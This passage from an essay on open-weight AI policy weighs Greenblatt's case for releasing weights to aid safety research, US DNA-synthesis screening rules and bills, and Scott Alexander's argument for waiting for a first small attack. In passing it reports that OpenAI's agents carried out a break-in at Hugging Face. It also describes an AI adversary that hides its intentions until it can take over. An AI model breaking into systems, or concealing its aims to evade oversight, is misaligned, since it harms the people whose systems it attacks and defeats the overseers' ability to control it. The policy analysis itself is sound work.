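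Greenblatt thought open weights probably do reduce that larger risk, because outside researchers can use them to study AI safety and the public can see what AI can do. He acknowledged that open models may also help outsiders make AI more powerful, which he considered probably bad. He didn't calculate the net benefit, and it is the least certain part of the argument. One commenter objected that safety researchers had hardly used DeepSeek's largest models and mostly worked with small ones. If so, developers could release the small models and withhold the large ones, and research would lose little until the small ones became dangerous too. The counter-argument was that researchers would use larger models more as their tools improved.

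Greenblatt didn't campaign for releasing these models. He said that a company doing so would be acting aggressively unless an impartial and legitimate body had made the decision. But he advised people who worry most about takeover not to campaign against release. He thought the releases probably did more good than harm by those people's priorities, and that fighting the many supporters of open weights would have significant downsides. He wasn't persuaded that the precedent would justify an early campaign, since its supporters would be fighting hard for something they only half believed in.

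Greenblatt suggested pressing companies to keep their safety commitments, test their models properly and report the results honestly. He said a company that published such a model should at least remove virology from its training data and publicly support better DNA screening. He would change his mind about release once models could speed up AI research by about half, or survive and copy themselves without human help, because open weights would then probably be harmful. He also thought the case for release would be much weaker if companies gave outside safety researchers better access to closed models.

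The loss Greenblatt describes matters for the fourth premise because it could be permanent. If safety research has to finish before very powerful AI arrives, a two-year delay could do harm that no later release can undo. Someone who thinks takeover is unlikely has little reason to accept this, and should be more troubled by the 100,000 deaths. Even someone who shares Greenblatt's fears might prefer to get the research by giving vetted researchers private access. Companies can later withdraw that access if the researchers never receive a copy of the weights.

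### Tightening the physical controls

Materials-first policy depends on governments being able to strengthen physical controls when models improve. American law is still far from allowing that. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) notes that the United States has no single enforceable law on biosafety and biosecurity, beyond a programme that covers certain dangerous agents and toxins.

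On November 5, 2026, the White House issued a national screening policy that will require researchers with federal life-science funding to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, from certified suppliers. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that these suppliers must have orders checked by a screener verified by NIST, the government's standards agency. Suppliers must also identify their customers, report any flagged order to the authorities, and keep records for at least eight years. Violators can lose federal funding for up to five years.

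The new screening policy improves on the framework it replaces, which relied mainly on suppliers vouching for themselves, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. But it won't be fully in force until October 2027, and it doesn't bind privately funded laboratories or suppliers that sell only to them. NTI adds that a later administration could revise the policy and that NIST's duties under it depend on funding. Equipment already sold is also hard to recall. The policy covers only new synthesis machines and merely encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange old ones, according to 王 (2026) in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*.

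Congress would have to pass a law to cover everyone. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill in January 2026, and PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026) records that a House bill went to committee on August 31. NTI wants the sponsors to combine the two bills and pass the result early in the Congress that begins in January 2027. The Senate bill, the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), would give the Commerce Department a year to write binding rules. If it became law in March 2027, the rules might not exist until March 2028, and suppliers would still have to adapt. The bill also provides for random tests of suppliers and damages of up to $750,000. Commerce would have to update the rules at least every two years, which would make them easier to tighten as models improve.

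*Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) lists gridlock in Congress, the limits of American jurisdiction and the risk that industry captures its regulator among the difficulties with synthesis screening. Jurisdiction may be the hardest, because by IFP's count only a quarter of the world's suppliers of gene-length DNA are in the United States, compared with a third in China and 11% in the European Union. ChinaTalk reports that firms with about 80% of global capacity already screen voluntarily, but a small supplier that doesn't screen can still fill a dangerous order, however little it adds to global capacity.

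IFP thinks DNA screening can work without being universal, as long as attackers can't tell which suppliers do it. It compares this with LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter that lets police track stolen cars. Car theft fell sharply in American cities that introduced LoJack, although fewer than 2% of cars had it, because thieves couldn't tell which ones did. IFP's modelling suggests that DNA screening achieves little when only a few suppliers do it, improves rapidly once more than 50–60% do, and becomes a serious barrier at around 70–80%. The United States, China and the European Union together have about 70% of suppliers. American rules can also influence foreign companies. One German supplier began using a better screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for American research grants.

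Governments can also undo physical controls, which is an argument against materials-first policy. The Trump administration scrapped the previous screening framework in 2025 and published a replacement 15 months after the deadline it had set itself. Anyone with a saved model could have kept using it in the meantime. A future president could weaken the new policy, or Congress could leave NIST unfunded, and the weights would still be available.

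Technology can weaken the controls even if politicians keep them in place. Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit that works on DNA screening, welcomed the November policy. But Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, warn that many current screening protocols may need improvement because of new laboratory techniques and more capable AI agents. They are optimistic about the improvements but accept that screening could prove less robust than they had hoped, and would then shift their effort elsewhere. As far as they know, nobody works full-time on securing benchtop machines.

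### Waiting for a first, smaller attack

Even if Congress moves slowly now, it might move faster after an attack. Scott Alexander, who is neutral about open weights, bases his argument on this expectation. He thinks the public hates preparing for a disaster but is eager to react, or overreact, once one has begun, and cites September 11, Covid-19 and the break-in at Hugging Face. He concludes that campaigning for early action takes a lot of effort and usually fails, so he would save it for dangers where acting only after the first small disaster would be too late.

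By that test, Alexander supports early action against AI takeover. An intelligent adversary would hide its intentions until it was ready to win, so there might be no small disaster to react to, and the research needed to prevent a takeover could take years. Criminals would not wait, so if they use open models for hacking, he expects billions of dollars in damage, a panic, and then a ban, long before the internet collapses.

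Alexander finds bioterrorism scarier, but thinks it will also come with a warning. Most people who try it are bad at it, and the median attack on Wikipedia's list of attacks by non-state groups killed no one. He reasons that AI will make attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times more effective. An attack that would have killed one person would then kill two, and he expects the government to respond by banning everything.

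His advice is mainly about how campaigners should use their limited influence. Open weights have many committed supporters, and he expects that fighting them would fail and use up goodwill the campaigners need for other causes. That may be good advice for campaigners, but it doesn't show that a government able to act should wait.

A later ban could stop law-abiding developers from publishing better models, make hosting sites delete the existing ones, and forbid data centres to run them for customers. This would keep the models from many casual users. If most of the countries able to develop such models joined in, it would also stop more capable ones from being released. But it couldn't remove the copies on private machines or prevent their owners from improving them. Alexander's plan is therefore safe only if society can live indefinitely with the best model already public on the day of the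 first attack.

The death toll of the first attack is a poor guide to how much harm a model could help people do. A clumsy attacker might kill two people with a model that could have helped a more competent attacker kill thousands. By the time the attack reveals the danger, thousands of people may already have the same model. Investigators may also fail to notice that AI was involved, because someone who runs a model privately leaves no records with its developer.

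Alexander's view has some historical support. Letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States in 2001, and by the following summer Congress had tightened the rules on who could hold dangerous agents. But those rules dealt with physical stocks, which laboratories could register, secure or destroy. The response to Covid-19 is less encouraging. The pandemic killed millions of people and led governments to close much of the economy, yet more than six years after it began, the United States still doesn't require every DNA supplier to screen orders.

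The strongest counterargument is one that Alexander raises himself. Bioterrorism is so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that nobody may attempt an attack between the point where AI doubles its effectiveness and the point where it multiplies it a thousandfold. The first AI-assisted attack would then be an enormous one. If warning attacks happen at random but at a steady average rate, the chance of getting none is:

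*chance of no warning = e^(−attacks per year × years between the two points)*

Suppose AI takes one year to get from the first point to the second. If noticeable attacks happen once every two years on average, the chance of no warning is 61%. Alexander replies that AI will probably make attacks more frequent as well as deadlier. If there were two a year on average, the chance of no warning would fall to 14%. These rates are invented, but they show that if Alexander is right about frequency, a warning would be much more likely, though still not certain.

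He also expects hacking alone to get the public's attention, and a ban prompted by hacking could come before any biological attack. This is plausible, since the damage would be frequent and visible. But in mid-November 2026, four months after the Hugging Face break-in, the Congressional Research Service found that Congress had still not enacted any law giving the government broad authority over AI. OpenAI's agents carried out that break-in, so it may have done little to turn people against open weights in particular. A hacking crisis might also lead to a remedy such as faster software updates, which would do nothing about biological weapons.
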